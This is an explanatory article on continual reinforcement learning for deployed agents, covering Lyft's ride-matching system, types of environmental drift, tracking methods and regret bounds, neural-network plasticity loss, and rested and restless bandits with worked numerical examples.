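# How deployed learning agents should adapt when their environment changes and they help to change it

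## Deployed agents and the ways their environments change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. The program is called an agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, which measures how good the result was, and it adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Companies now run such agents in live services that match drivers with passengers, recommend content and complete code as programmers type. Unlike the rules of backgammon, the market for rides changes from one season to the next, and the program that assigns the rides contributes to the change. The study of agents that must keep adapting in such conditions is called continual reinforcement learning, though some authors call it lifelong or non-stationary reinforcement learning.

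### The agent loop in a ride-matching system

The ride-hailing company Lyft deployed an agent of this kind in all its markets in 2021. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first documented ride-matching algorithm that learns while it operates. Every few seconds, the system gathers the waiting requests and free drivers, gives each possible pairing a learned weight, and picks the set of pairings with the largest total weight.

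Lyft's engineers model the problem from the viewpoint of a single driver. The observation is the driver's location and the time, together with nearby supply and demand. The action is to serve a given request or to wait, and the reward is the driver's earnings from the trip, or zero for waiting. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from its observations; here, the policy is to solve the pairing problem with the current weights. Those weights come from a value function V(s), which estimates what an average driver in situation s will earn over the next few hours. In the engineers' example, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am and one earns $300 while the other earns $150, so the value of being there at that hour is the average, $225. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, a trip is worth its fare plus the value of the place where it ends, minus the value of the place where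 it starts. A cheap ride into a busy district can therefore rank above a more expensive one to an empty suburb.

After each trip a learning rule corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ the destination, d the length of the trip, γ a discount factor that makes later money count for less, and α the learning rate, the fraction of each error that is added to the estimate. For example, suppose V(s) is 225, γ is 1, α is 0.1, and a $45 trip ends where the value is 200. The fare plus the value at the destination is 245, which is 20 more than the current estimate of 225, so the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to 227. The next round of matching uses the new estimate.

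Many agents also explore, meaning they take some actions to learn their results rather than because those actions look best. A matching system that never sent anyone to a district with a low estimated value would be unlikely to detect that the district had become busy.

### The Markov decision process and what it takes for granted

The usual mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). The survey *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2022) defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, the reward function r(s, a) gives the expected reward, and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent looks for a policy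 that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. In a finite MDP, at least one policy is best in every state, so learning has a natural end when the agent finds such a policy and can use it from then on.

Deployment violates three of the assumptions behind this picture. One is that p and r stay fixed. Azagirre and colleagues state that a ride-hailing market violates this assumption because one-off events change supply and demand.

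Another is that the agent can start again. A game-playing program can play a million games from the same opening position, but an agent that trades in a market gets a single run. Without an accurate simulator, it cannot go back in time and try a different strategy, as *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out.

The third assumption, a form of ergodicity, is that the agent can return to any state it has left. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who has read their sentence can never return to the state of not having read it. They argue that when an agent cannot return to earlier states, nobody can estimate its expected sum of rewards, because an estimate needs repeated runs from roughly the same starting point.

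Their replacement is the history process. An environment e takes the whole history of actions and observations, plus the next action, and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Once a history h has happened, the agent in effect faces a new environment, e_h, which gives the probabilities of later observations given h. Lyft's market after the Covid-19 pandemic is an example, because no sequence of matches can return it to its 2019 state. The formalism assumes very little, and it allows problems in which the best agents never stop learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines the field by this property.

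### What causes the change

Drift, in what follows, means change over time in the environment's dynamics or in the reward process, and the reward process is whatever produces the agent's reward: the world, the measuring system and the people who judge. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, classify drift by its cause. They treat the agent's life as a sequence of environments M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and write Hᵢ for the record of what the agent did and observed in Mᵢ. The next environment then arrives with probability

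Pr(Mᵢ₊₁ | Mᵢ, Hᵢ).

Drift is external when Hᵢ makes no difference to this probability, and agent-caused when the change results from what Hᵢ contains. It is mixed when the environment would have changed anyway but the agent's actions affect how it changes. Researchers call these three kinds passive, active and hybrid non-stationarity. A robot's motors are a mixed case because they corrode with age and also wear faster the more vigorously the robot moves. Public health is another, because it depends both on changes in hospitals and on the treatments that earlier policies made available.

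Whether a change counts as drift depends on what the state includes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, cite Lyft as their main example of an agent that changes its own environment, because each match moves a driver, which alters the supply for later matches. In Lyft's own model, the state includes the driver's position and the nearby supply, so moving a driver is an ordinary transition. Both descriptions are sound, but "drift" is more useful if it covers only changes in what the state leaves out. Agent-caused drift would occur on either description if drivers noticed that the system favoured the city centre and responded by waiting there unasked or logging off earlier, because the same match in the same recorded state would then have different consequences from last year's.

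Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after deployment, the first of which is the agent's own actions. Lyft's tests suggest how long these actions take to have an effect. The engineers switched the new matching algorithm on and off in alternating blocks of hours, and after each switch to the new one, most measures of the market took two to three hours to settle. The algorithm can move drivers only by giving them trips that somebody has requested, so the spread of drivers improves slowly as its matches accumulate.

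The most familiar changes come from outside the agent. On New Year's Eve in Miami, for example, demand for rides rose while drivers were scarce. Lyft's estimates of driver value rose above the previous week's, stayed high for several days, and returned to similar levels by the end of the week.

People also revise the goals. New York City sets a minimum for what Uber and Lyft drivers earn per trip by dividing a basic rate by the utilization rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger. At 50 percent utilization, a trip with a basic rate of $20 must pay at least $40. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission meant this formula to discourage the companies from signing up more drivers than they could keep busy. According to the commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the companies kept signing up drivers and instead locked working drivers out of the app, which raised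 measured utilization and cut the drivers' income. The revised rule lowers the industry's time-based utilization rate from 58 percent to 53.3 percent, a figure the commission calculated from the latest twelve months without lockouts so that the lockouts would not distort it. Gothamist's *NYC bans Uber and Lyft from randomly barring drivers from working* (2025) reports the adoption of the rules in June 2025 and, on the commission's figures, a 5 percent rise in pay. The learners here were companies, but a dispatch program built to keep utilization high under the old formula would also have been pursuing a target that the regulator had withdrawn after June 2025.

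The remaining source of change is situations that never came up in training. Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Behdin and colleagues consider unfamiliar code the main reason it needs to keep learning. Such code may have existed for years and be new only to the agent, so this is not drift in the strict sense. The practical difficulty is much the same, though, because in both cases the agent's past experience is a poor guide to the results of its next action.

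### Three things that people call a change of reward

Suppose an agent that matches drivers with riders receives a reward combining drivers' earnings and riders' ratings, and its average reward falls by a tenth within a month. At least three events could have caused the fall.

The same action may earn less because the environment has changed. For example, if trips have become shorter, a match that used to bring in $20 might now bring in $18. The reward still measures the same thing, so the agent should lower its estimates and look for better actions. The learning rule above does this on its own.

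The judges' standards may instead have shifted. The best-documented shifts are towards higher scores. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' ratings of sellers had grown markedly more positive in five online marketplaces. They distinguish between buyers being more satisfied and buyers giving higher marks without being more satisfied. For one marketplace, their earlier working paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributes at least 35 to 45 percent of the rise to lower standards. It proposes that scores inflate because giving a bad mark has a downside for the rater. Raters were candid while their feedback stayed private, but scores began to inflate once it suddenly became public. Ride-hailing looks especially exposed because anything below five stars puts an Uber or Lyft driver at risk of losing access to the platform, as *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024)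 notes.

If the average rating rises from 4.6 to 4.8 and lower standards account for 40 percent of the increase (again, invented figures), an agent that takes ratings at face value credits its policy with 0.2 of a star when riders' experience improved by only 0.12. The measure needs correcting, but the policy may not need to change. Correcting the measure requires evidence that does not depend on the same judgement. Lyft's trial had such evidence, because cancellations by riders fell by 3 percent over the same weeks that five-star ratings rose by 1 percent under the new algorithm. The trial also compared alternating hours, so a gradual fall in standards would have affected both sides about equally. These methods do not settle what to do when the agent itself has changed what the judges want, which is a harder problem.

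Finally, the designers may have changed the objective, for instance by giving more weight to waiting times. The streets, riders and drivers have not changed, so what the agent has learned about transitions is still valid, but its stored rewards are out of date. If the logs contain the reward's inputs (fares, waits, ratings), engineers can recompute the old rewards under the new formula and retrain at once. Otherwise, they have to collect new data. Relying on the ordinary learning rule is worse because it replaces old estimates gradually. At a learning rate of 0.1, about 35 percent of the old estimate remains after ten updates, and in the meantime the agent pursues an unintended mix of the old and new objectives.

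The reward record shows the same fall of a tenth in each of these cases, so the record alone is not enough to tell them apart. An agent that mistakes harsher marking for a worse world will abandon districts that are as good as ever, and engineers who mistake a real loss for harsher marking will rescale the reward and hide the loss.

### Is drift only a hidden state?

One objection to the notion of drift is that the world may follow fixed laws, and what looks like change may be the effect of things the agent does not see. Khetarpal and colleagues accept this as one of two legitimate views and show that a problem whose transitions or rewards vary with time can always be translated into one with fixed laws. When the time t is added to the state s, the transition function over the pairs [s, t] no longer changes. If the agent observes s but not t, the result is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP,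 in which the agent has to infer part of the state from its observations. Chandak and colleagues accept that the translation also works for drift the agent causes, since one very large POMDP can contain every environment that the agent might bring about.

Inferring the hidden conditions is also the better approach when they recur. A taxi driver, for example, meets the morning rush, the lunch hour and the evening rush every day, and an agent that recognizes which one it is in doesn't have to relearn the city each time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) built an agent that infers such hidden parameters, and it did substantially better than standard methods on a range of simulated control tasks. Its design assumes that the parameters change only between episodes, which the paper acknowledges may be unrealistic. *Preparing for Black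 Swans* (2024) describes a more general limit. It argues that methods of this kind have good guarantees when the number of hidden states is finite or grows slowly enough, but are inadequate when continuous disturbance keeps adding new ones.

The translation makes time t part of the state. Since t never repeats, no full state [s, t] occurs twice, so the agent has no repeated visits to average over, even though the transition function is fixed. The standard methods for a single unending run require that the agent can always revisit every state. Chandak and colleagues observe that in health care, nobody can revisit past years.

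*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which this difficulty arises without drift. In the first of two environments, the agent starts in a state where action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a second state where the reward is 0 forever. The second environment is the same, but with a and b swapped. Neither environment changes, and the agent sees the full state in both. If it does not know which one it is in, its first action may trap it, and every algorithm loses reward in proportion to the length of the run in at least one of the two. The problem would be trivial with resets, because the agent could try an action, see what happens and start again.

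The objection is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help the learner. An agent with only one history needs some regularity to carry over from the past to the future, and someone has to assume what that regularity is. Khetarpal and colleagues list the usual candidates, such as a limit on the speed of change or long stable periods between jumps. Chandak and colleagues assume that a policy's performance may change but that the way it changes stays the same. They also give a counterexample, a motor that wears out with no visible effect on performance until it breaks.

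## Keeping up with change from outside

An agent with a single history has to assume that something carries over from the past. The simplest assumption is that recent experience resembles the present more closely than old experience does. Tracking methods rely on this assumption and adapt to the environment's current behaviour without modelling how the agent's own actions change it. They suit external drift, which is change that would have happened whatever the agent did. The main design choice is how quickly to discard old experience.

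### Four ways to discard old data

An agent might estimate the average reward of an action, such as waiting for passengers at an airport, by averaging every reward it has received for that action. After n rewards, the next one moves the average by only about 1/n of the difference between them, so the estimate responds less and less to new rewards. If the true mean rises by d at every step, the average falls further behind, lagging by about dn/2 after n steps.

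A sliding window prevents this by averaging only the latest w rewards. Discounting keeps every reward but weights one that is k steps old by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1, so a reward's influence shrinks gradually instead of ending at a fixed age.

A learning rate that never reaches zero has the same effect as discounting. The rule

estimate ← estimate + α (reward − estimate)

gives a reward that is k steps old the weight α(1 − α)^k. In a fixed environment it makes sense to let α shrink towards zero, because the noise then averages out. In a drifting environment, the same schedule would eventually stop the estimate from responding. Under steady drift, a constant α produces the same lag and the same noise as a window of 2/α − 1 rewards, so α = 0.1 corresponds to a window of 19. The agent then stores one number instead of nineteen. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed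 Bandits*, note the same advantage for discounting: a window needs room for every reward inside it, while the memory that discounting needs depends only on the number of actions.

The remaining method is to restart, discarding the old estimates and learning afresh, either at fixed intervals or when a statistical test signals a change. Restarting after a detected change suits environments that stay stable for long periods and then change abruptly, because between changes the agent can use all the data it has collected since the last restart.

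An agent can restart its exploration without discarding what it has learned. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) presents MORPHIN, a learner that keeps its table of estimates when it detects a change but returns to exploring at the maximum rate. Its learning rate rises when its predictions are badly wrong, then falls back to a base value above zero. MORPHIN was tested on a 9-by-9 grid in which the goal moved to the opposite corner every 300 episodes. It found the new goal after about 136, 175 and 168 episodes following the first three moves. A standard learner needed 256 episodes after the first move and never settled after the later ones. Over the whole run, MORPHIN used about 23,300 steps, compared with 40,700 for the standard learner. However, the comparison mostly shows the value of exploring again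 at all, because the standard learner's exploration fell on a fixed schedule and never rose again.

At a simulated traffic junction, MORPHIN recovered quickly when traffic grew heavier, but its test for change did not detect a later shift to lighter traffic because the new rewards were within the range of those it had already received.

### How long the memory should be

A long window averages away more noise but contains more outdated rewards. Suppose each reward has noise of standard deviation s and the mean moves steadily by d per step. The average of the last w rewards reflects the mean at the middle of the window, about w/2 steps ago, so it is off by about dw/2. Noise adds a variance of s²/w. The expected squared error is therefore about

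d²w²/4 + s²/w.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives d²w/2 = s²/w², and hence

w = (2s²/d²)^(1/3).

With s = 1, the best window is about 27 rewards when d = 0.01 and about 126 when d = 0.001. When drift is ten times slower, the best window is only 4.6 times longer. The squared errors below, calculated from the formula, show what happens when the window is chosen for the wrong rate of drift.

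| Drift per step | Window of 27 | Window of 126 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.405 |
| 0.001 | 0.037 | 0.012 |

Using the long window when drift is fast multiplies the error by about seven, while using the short window when drift is slow multiplies it by about three. The first increase is larger because the squared error from lag grows with the square of w, while the noise term falls only in proportion to 1/w. An engineer who is unsure how fast the drift is should therefore favour the shorter window.

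### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

The window calculation concerns an estimate, but what matters to an operator is lost reward. Theorists usually study this loss in the multi-armed bandit, a problem with K actions and no states, named after a row of slot machines. At each step the agent picks an action and sees the reward of that action only. Dynamic regret is the reward lost against choosing the best action at every moment:

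Dynamic regret = Σₜ (μₜ* − μₜ)

Here μₜ* is the expected reward of the best action at step t, and μₜ is that of the action the agent chose.

The older standard compares the agent with the best single action for the whole run, so it can miss large losses. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0 and swap places every hundred steps. An agent that always picks the same action has zero regret by the older standard, because no other single action would do better. Its dynamic regret averages half a unit per step. However, dynamic regret takes the swaps as given, so it leaves out any reward the agent could have gained by changing the environment. Policy regret, which becomes relevant when the agent causes drift, includes that reward.

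No useful guarantee is possible if the rewards may change without limit. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore introduced a variation budget V into the bandit problem. The largest change in any action's expected reward at each step, summed over all T steps, must not exceed V. A single jump from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.6 to this sum, and so does a drift of 0.001 per step over 600 steps.

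The budget V is a crude measure of difficulty. If the rewards of all actions rise and fall together, as when demand goes up across a whole city, V may be large even though the best action never changes. The guarantees below hold even for the worst environment within the budget, and a real one may be much easier.

### Where the exponents come from

Besbes and colleagues proved that the smallest worst-case regret any method can guarantee is of order

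(KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

up to a factor that grows slowly with the number of actions. For a fixed number of actions, this is the rate V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

The window calculation suggests the exponents. At the best window, the typical error of the estimate (the square root of the squared error) is proportional to d^(1/3). An agent that compares actions using estimates with errors of that size will lose a similar amount per step, so its loss over the run scales as T·d^(1/3). Steady drift uses a budget of V = dT, and substituting d = V/T gives V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

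To prove that no method can do better, Besbes and colleagues constructed an environment that is as hard as the budget permits. They divided the run into batches of B steps. At the start of each batch, they picked one action at random and made its reward higher than the others' by a small amount ε.

1. Telling two actions apart when they differ by ε takes about 1/ε² samples. If ε is about 1/√B, a batch ends before the agent can reliably find the better action.
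2. The agent therefore loses about ε per step, or √B per batch. With T/B batches, the total loss is about T/√B.
3. Shorter batches make the loss larger, but each change of the best action uses ε of the budget. The changes add up to about T/B^(3/2), which must not exceed V.
4. The shortest batch the budget allows is therefore B = (T/V)^(2/3), and the loss is V^(1/3)T^(2/3).

With a million steps and a budget of 1, each batch is 10,000 steps long and the better action is ahead by 0.01, ignoring constants and the number of actions. The agent loses about 100 in each of the hundred batches, or 10,000 in all. In a fixed environment, the worst-case loss is of order √T, which is 1,000.

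Simple tracking methods reach the rate. Besbes and colleagues reached it by restarting a standard bandit algorithm at fixed intervals. Wei and Srivastava proved that restarts and sliding windows both reach it, and that discounting does so up to an extra factor of ln T. Their restart interval is K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), which depends on drift in the same way as the best window. The rate describes how losses grow but gives little indication of their size. For two actions, a million steps and a budget of 1, the explicit bound in Wei and Srivastava's proof for restarts is roughly 650,000, while the most an agent could lose is a million.

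If drift never slows down, V grows in proportion to T. Substituting V = dT into the rate gives a loss of order d^(1/3)·T, so the average loss per step never approaches zero. At d = 0.001, the average is of order 0.1. Besbes and colleagues draw this conclusion for any budget that is linear in T. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, add that under gradual, continuous change, the average loss can approach zero only if the environment settles down. Better tracking can reduce the loss, but a deployed agent facing steady drift should not expect to finish learning.

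Besbes and colleagues simulated their restart method on two actions whose rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, repeating each setting 20,000 times. With a fixed budget, regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3). When the budget grew as T^0.9, regret grew linearly with T, slightly faster than the predicted T^0.97.

### From bandits to full reinforcement learning

In a Markov decision process, both the rewards and the state transitions can drift, so *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate budget for each. Dynamic regret becomes the sum, over all episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy for that episode and the value of the policy the agent used.

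Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, extend the bandit results to reinforcement learning by treating each policy as one arm of a bandit. The drift between two episodes is the largest possible change in any policy's expected reward. For one standard learning algorithm, they bound this drift by the sum of the changes in rewards, weighted by the episode length H, and the changes in transition probabilities, weighted by H². Changes in transitions get more weight because a driver who ends up in a different district also earns differently on every later trip.

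With this translation, the rate V^(1/3)T^(2/3) holds for MDPs that restart after each episode. If the environment changes abruptly and only a few times, a better rate of √(LT) is available, where L is the number of stationary stretches. For five stretches and a million episodes, this is about 2,200. Outside bandits, according to Wei and Luo, a fixed window, discount or restart interval gives at best L^(1/3)T^(2/3), or about 17,000 in the same case. This difference is the theoretical argument for restarting when a change is detected if changes are rare.

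The guarantees are weaker for a single run without restarts, the case closest to deployment. Wei and Luo's method reaches the same rates there only if it is given either the amount or number of changes, or a limit on how long it can take to get from any state to any other. Without this information, the regret bound grows by a term of order T^(3/4). All these results assume that the sequence of changes is fixed in advance, so they cover only external drift.

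Computation sets another limit. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023), in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that has correct values for every state when the reward or transition probabilities of one state-action pair change. Unless a widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory is false, updating the values after this small change requires nearly a full recalculation in the worst case, with almost as many operations as there are states. Adding a new state-action pair is considerably easier. In practice, systems settle for approximate values.

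### Does the agent need to know how fast the world changes?

The best window, discount factor and restart interval all depend on V/T, which nobody knows in advance for a market. Wei and Luo proposed a method called MASTER that doesn't need this value. It runs copies of an ordinary learning algorithm on random schedules of different lengths and always follows the active copy with the shortest schedule. Short copies detect large changes quickly, while long ones collect enough data to reveal small changes. If either of two tests finds rewards inconsistent with the copies' predictions, MASTER restarts everything. Wei and Luo claimed that it achieves the optimal rate for bandits and episodic MDPs without knowledge of V or L.

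Gerogiannis and colleagues showed in 2024 that MASTER's tests cannot trigger in any run shorter than 1.24 billion steps, or about 39 years at one decision per second. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which caps the difference that the tests measure, and in shorter runs the thresholds stay above that cap. In those runs, MASTER behaves much like a method that restarts at random. Its regret bound also exceeds the largest possible loss for any run of up to 4 × 10^14 steps.

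In *DARLING*, the same researchers (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) have since reported an error in the proof itself. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random schedule, but it keeps using the original probabilities. The researchers say this invalidates the bound and that they know of no repair. This is the judgement of a group with a rival method, but their finding about the thresholds holds even if someone repairs the proof.

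Their alternative, DARLING, separates detection from learning. At regular intervals it runs an episode of random actions and uses the results only to test whether rewards or transitions have changed. If a test detects a change, DARLING restarts the learner. For abrupt changes, it achieves the best possible rate without needing the number of changes in advance. The proof assumes that changes are far enough apart for the tests to work and that random actions can reach every state, so the guarantee still depends on some knowledge of the environment.

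DARLING earned the most reward in every setting with abrupt changes in simulations on ten benchmarks, with 50,000 episodes each and up to 659 changes on average. It did so although the benchmarks violated its assumptions in almost all cases. It also did well under gradual drift, which its proof does not cover. However, it needs a separate test for each reward and each transition, so even a problem with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode requires 1,000 reward tests and 20,000 transition tests.

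An agent can't avoid some loss from not knowing, because an action it has stopped choosing may improve without its noticing. For a family of problems with one hidden improvement, *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between regret when nothing changes and regret when something does. In an invented example, an action earns 0.1 less reward per step than the usual one, and the agent needs about 100 trials to notice if it becomes 0.1 better than the usual one. If the agent tries it on 1 percent of 100,000 steps, it loses about 100 in total when nothing changes. If the action improves early on, the agent takes 10,000 steps to notice and loses about 1,000. Cutting the trials to 0.1 percent of steps reduces the first loss to 10 but raises the second to about 10,000.

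Even a rough estimate of the rate of drift is useful. In the window formula, overestimating d by a factor of two raises the squared error by only 19 percent, and underestimating d by a factor of two raises the error by 26 percent. An operator who knows roughly how fast a market moves can therefore come close to the best window without a method that adapts to every possible rate.

### Neural networks that forget or stop learning

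The results so far mostly concern tables of estimates or simple formulas. Deployed agents often use neural networks, which have two further problems when they learn for a long time.

An agent that keeps learning as its environment changes risks catastrophic forgetting, which Padakandla (2020), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments*, describes as losing the policies learned in earlier environments while learning in new ones. It happens because the same weights serve many situations. Suppose a very small network predicts extra ride requests by adding one weight at night and another when it rains. After a wet season in which rainy nights brought 2 extra requests, both weights are 1. In the dry season that follows, nights bring no extra requests, so training moves the night weight to 0. The rain weight stays at 1 because it never rains. On the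 next rainy night, the network predicts 1 extra request instead of 2. A night weight of 0 and a rain weight of 2 would have fitted both seasons, so the network had enough capacity and went wrong only because it trained on one season at a time.

Mixing stored examples of rainy nights into the later training would have prevented this. But stored examples become outdated, which is why the agent uses a window. Whether to keep them depends on whether the old conditions will return. Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that a continual learner must stay good at everything it once learned, and compare it to someone who played tennis as a child and has not practised since. A ride-matching agent may be able to forget last winter's road closures without harm, but it still needs to remember how rain affects demand.

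A learner that stores its values in a table can also lose old knowledge when a change in the environment means overwriting an existing entry. In the grid experiment by de la Rosa and colleagues, the standard learner ended up with high values only for the latest goal, while MORPHIN also kept high values for earlier goals.

The other problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses the ability to learn anything new. Unlike forgetting, it hurts performance on the current task, even with plenty of fresh data. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues documented it in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Nature, 2024). They trained one network on a long sequence of tasks drawn from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. The 2023 preprint reports that accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent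 on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The researchers found the same loss in reinforcement learning, including in a simulated walking robot when the friction of the ground kept changing.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values throughout training. In their experiments, only methods that kept adding random variation to the network preserved plasticity indefinitely. Restarting the whole network would also restore plasticity, but it would erase everything the network had learned. Resetting little-used units erases much less, though it does not in itself protect old skills from later training.

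This limits what a constant learning rate can guarantee. In a table, a rate of 0.1 moves an entry a tenth of the way towards each new result, however long the agent has been learning, but a network with the same rate may respond less and less as its units fall out of use. MORPHIN's rule for raising the learning rate after large errors may therefore not carry over to networks. De la Rosa and colleagues tested it only on tables, and in 2026 they listed extending it to deep networks as future work.

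## Change that the agent's own actions cause

Tracking methods treat the environment's changes as independent of the agent's actions. Chandak and colleagues use a simple robot to show what goes wrong when the agent causes those changes. The robot does one task a day. It can walk, which gives a return of 8, or run, which finishes the task sooner and gives a return of 10. Running also wears out the motors, so each day of running lowers the return from both walking and running on later days.

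Suppose, for illustration, that each day of running reduces all later returns by 1 percent. A robot that runs every day earns 10 on the first day, 9.90 on the second and 9.80 on the third. Its total after n days is 1000(1 − 0.99^n). A robot that walks every day earns 8 a day, for a total of 8n.

| Day | Earned that day by running | Total from always running | Total from always walking |
|---|---|---|---|
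| 1 | 10.00 | 10.0 | 8 |
| 23 | 8.02 | 206.4 | 184 |
| 47 | 6.30 | 376.5 | 376 |
| 48 | 6.24 | 382.7 | 384 |
| 100 | 3.70 | 634.0 | 800 |

By day 23, running has earned about 22 more than walking. After that, the worn robot earns less a day by running than an undamaged one earns by walking, and on day 48 the total earned by walking overtakes the total earned by running.

If the robot runs on the first day and walks on the other 99, it gains 2 on the first day and then loses 0.08 on each later day, for a total loss of 7.92. The gain appears immediately in the record for running, but the loss is spread over the 99 days of walking.

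### Why a tracking agent keeps running

On day 48, a robot that has always run can earn 6.24 by running again or 4.99 by walking. Wear has reduced both returns in the same proportion, so running still earns a quarter more than walking, as on every other day. An agent that estimates today's returns perfectly will therefore run every day. A shorter window would only make the estimates more current, and a restart would discard the data but leave the motors worn.

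Forecasting the trend can mislead too. If the robot mostly runs and occasionally tries walking, the return it records from walking goes down. A method that extrapolates this decline predicts that walking will keep getting worse, although the decline would stop if the robot only walked. Chandak and colleagues designed an estimator called OPEN to correct for this error when predicting how a policy will perform.

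Researchers call a policy like running "stable" because it is the best policy for the environment that its use produces. But running is not the optimal policy when its effect on the environment is taken into account.

### Rested and restless rewards

Bandit theory has two standard models of changing rewards. An option has rested rewards if its expected reward changes only when the agent uses it, so that the expected reward is a function μ(n) of the number of earlier uses, n. An option has restless rewards if its expected reward changes with time whatever the agent does, so that the expected reward is a function μ(t) of the time step, t. Restless rewards are external drift, and rested rewards are the simplest kind of agent-caused drift.

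*Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of rested rewards that decay: users get bored with an item a recommender keeps showing them, and extra lessons help a student less once they have mastered the topic. News is an example of restless decay because it goes out of date whether or not anyone recommends it.

When all rewards decay in only one of these ways, it is optimal to always take the option with the highest current reward, which is called the greedy policy. For restless rewards, the agent's choices don't affect later rewards, so it should take the best one available at each step. For rested rewards, which Heidari and colleagues analysed in 2016, each option is like a stack of banknotes in decreasing order of value, from which the agent can take only the top note. Taking the largest visible note at each of T steps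 yields the T largest notes in all the stacks, so no other order can do better.

When each option's reward declines only as the agent chooses it, an agent learning from noisy results does almost as well as one whose rewards are fixed. The 2019 paper proves that the agent's regret, measured against the best sequence of choices, is of order √(KT) for K options and T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This is the usual rate for fixed rewards. The agent loses little reward on a song that has become boring because its own plays reveal the decline as it happens.

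The direction of change matters. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, while another starts at 0.2 and gains 0.01 with each use until it reaches 0.9. Over 1,000 steps, the second option earns about 875 and the first 500. A greedy agent never leaves the first, because the second pays less for its first thirty uses. Genalti, Mussi and colleagues (2024) state in *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* that if rewards rise with use by ever smaller amounts, and using one option does not affect the others, the optimal policy is to choose the option with the largest total reward over the whole run and stay with it.

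### When use and time both reduce rewards

Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, show that the greedy policy can fail badly when one option decays with use and another with time. Their counterexample needs only two options and no noise. Over a run of 100 steps, it looks like this:

- The rested option pays 1 for its first 50 uses and 0 after that.
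- The restless option pays 0.5 during the first 50 steps and 0 after that.

In a 100-step run, a greedy agent uses the rested option for the first 50 steps and earns 50, after which both options pay nothing. A better plan is to use the restless option in the first half, earning 25, and the rested option in the second half, earning 50, for a total of 75. This works because the rested option keeps its value while unused, whereas the restless option pays only in the first half. The greedy agent's loss of 25 is a quarter of the run's length, and this share stays the same however long the run is.

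The greedy agent in this example knows both current rewards exactly but not how they will change, and a learner cannot find that out in time. Suppose a second environment is identical except that the rested option yields 1 forever. The best plan there is to use the rested option throughout, for a total of 100. The two environments produce identical rewards during the first 50 steps, so the learner must behave identically in both. Suppose it takes the restless option x times in that half. In the second environment, it loses at least x/2, because each of those steps yielded 0.5 instead of 1. In the first environment, it loses at least (50 − x)/2, because it missed a reward of 0.5 on each of the other 50 − x steps. The larger of these two losses is smallest at x = 25, where both are 12.5. In general, every learner loses at least T/8 in one of the two environments.

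Seznec and colleagues' RAW-UCB algorithm comes close to the best possible rate for either kind of decay alone, without needing the kind to be specified. For each option, it averages the latest reward, the latest two, the latest three and so on, and adds a margin for noise to each average. Because rewards only fall, each of these sums is very likely to be at least as high as the option's next reward. RAW-UCB uses the smallest sum as the option's estimate and picks the option with the largest estimate. It doesn't require choosing a window length, and because rewards never rise, it needs no extra exploration to check whether a neglected option has improved.

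### When using one option changes another

Running lowers the return from walking as well as from running, so the robot fits neither model. Genalti and colleagues study such interactions by linking options in a graph. Each use of an option moves it, and every option linked to it, one step along its own reward curve. Rewards are rested if no two different options are linked, and restless if every option is linked to every other. The robot still doesn't fit exactly, because links in the graph work in both directions and every option affects itself, whereas walking causes no wear.

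For decaying rewards, the greedy policy remains optimal if the options fall into separate groups in which every option is linked to every other. For general graphs, computing the best plan is NP-hard even when the rewards are fully known, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Genalti and colleagues also prove that for every graph without the group structure, there are rewards for which any learner loses at least T/12.

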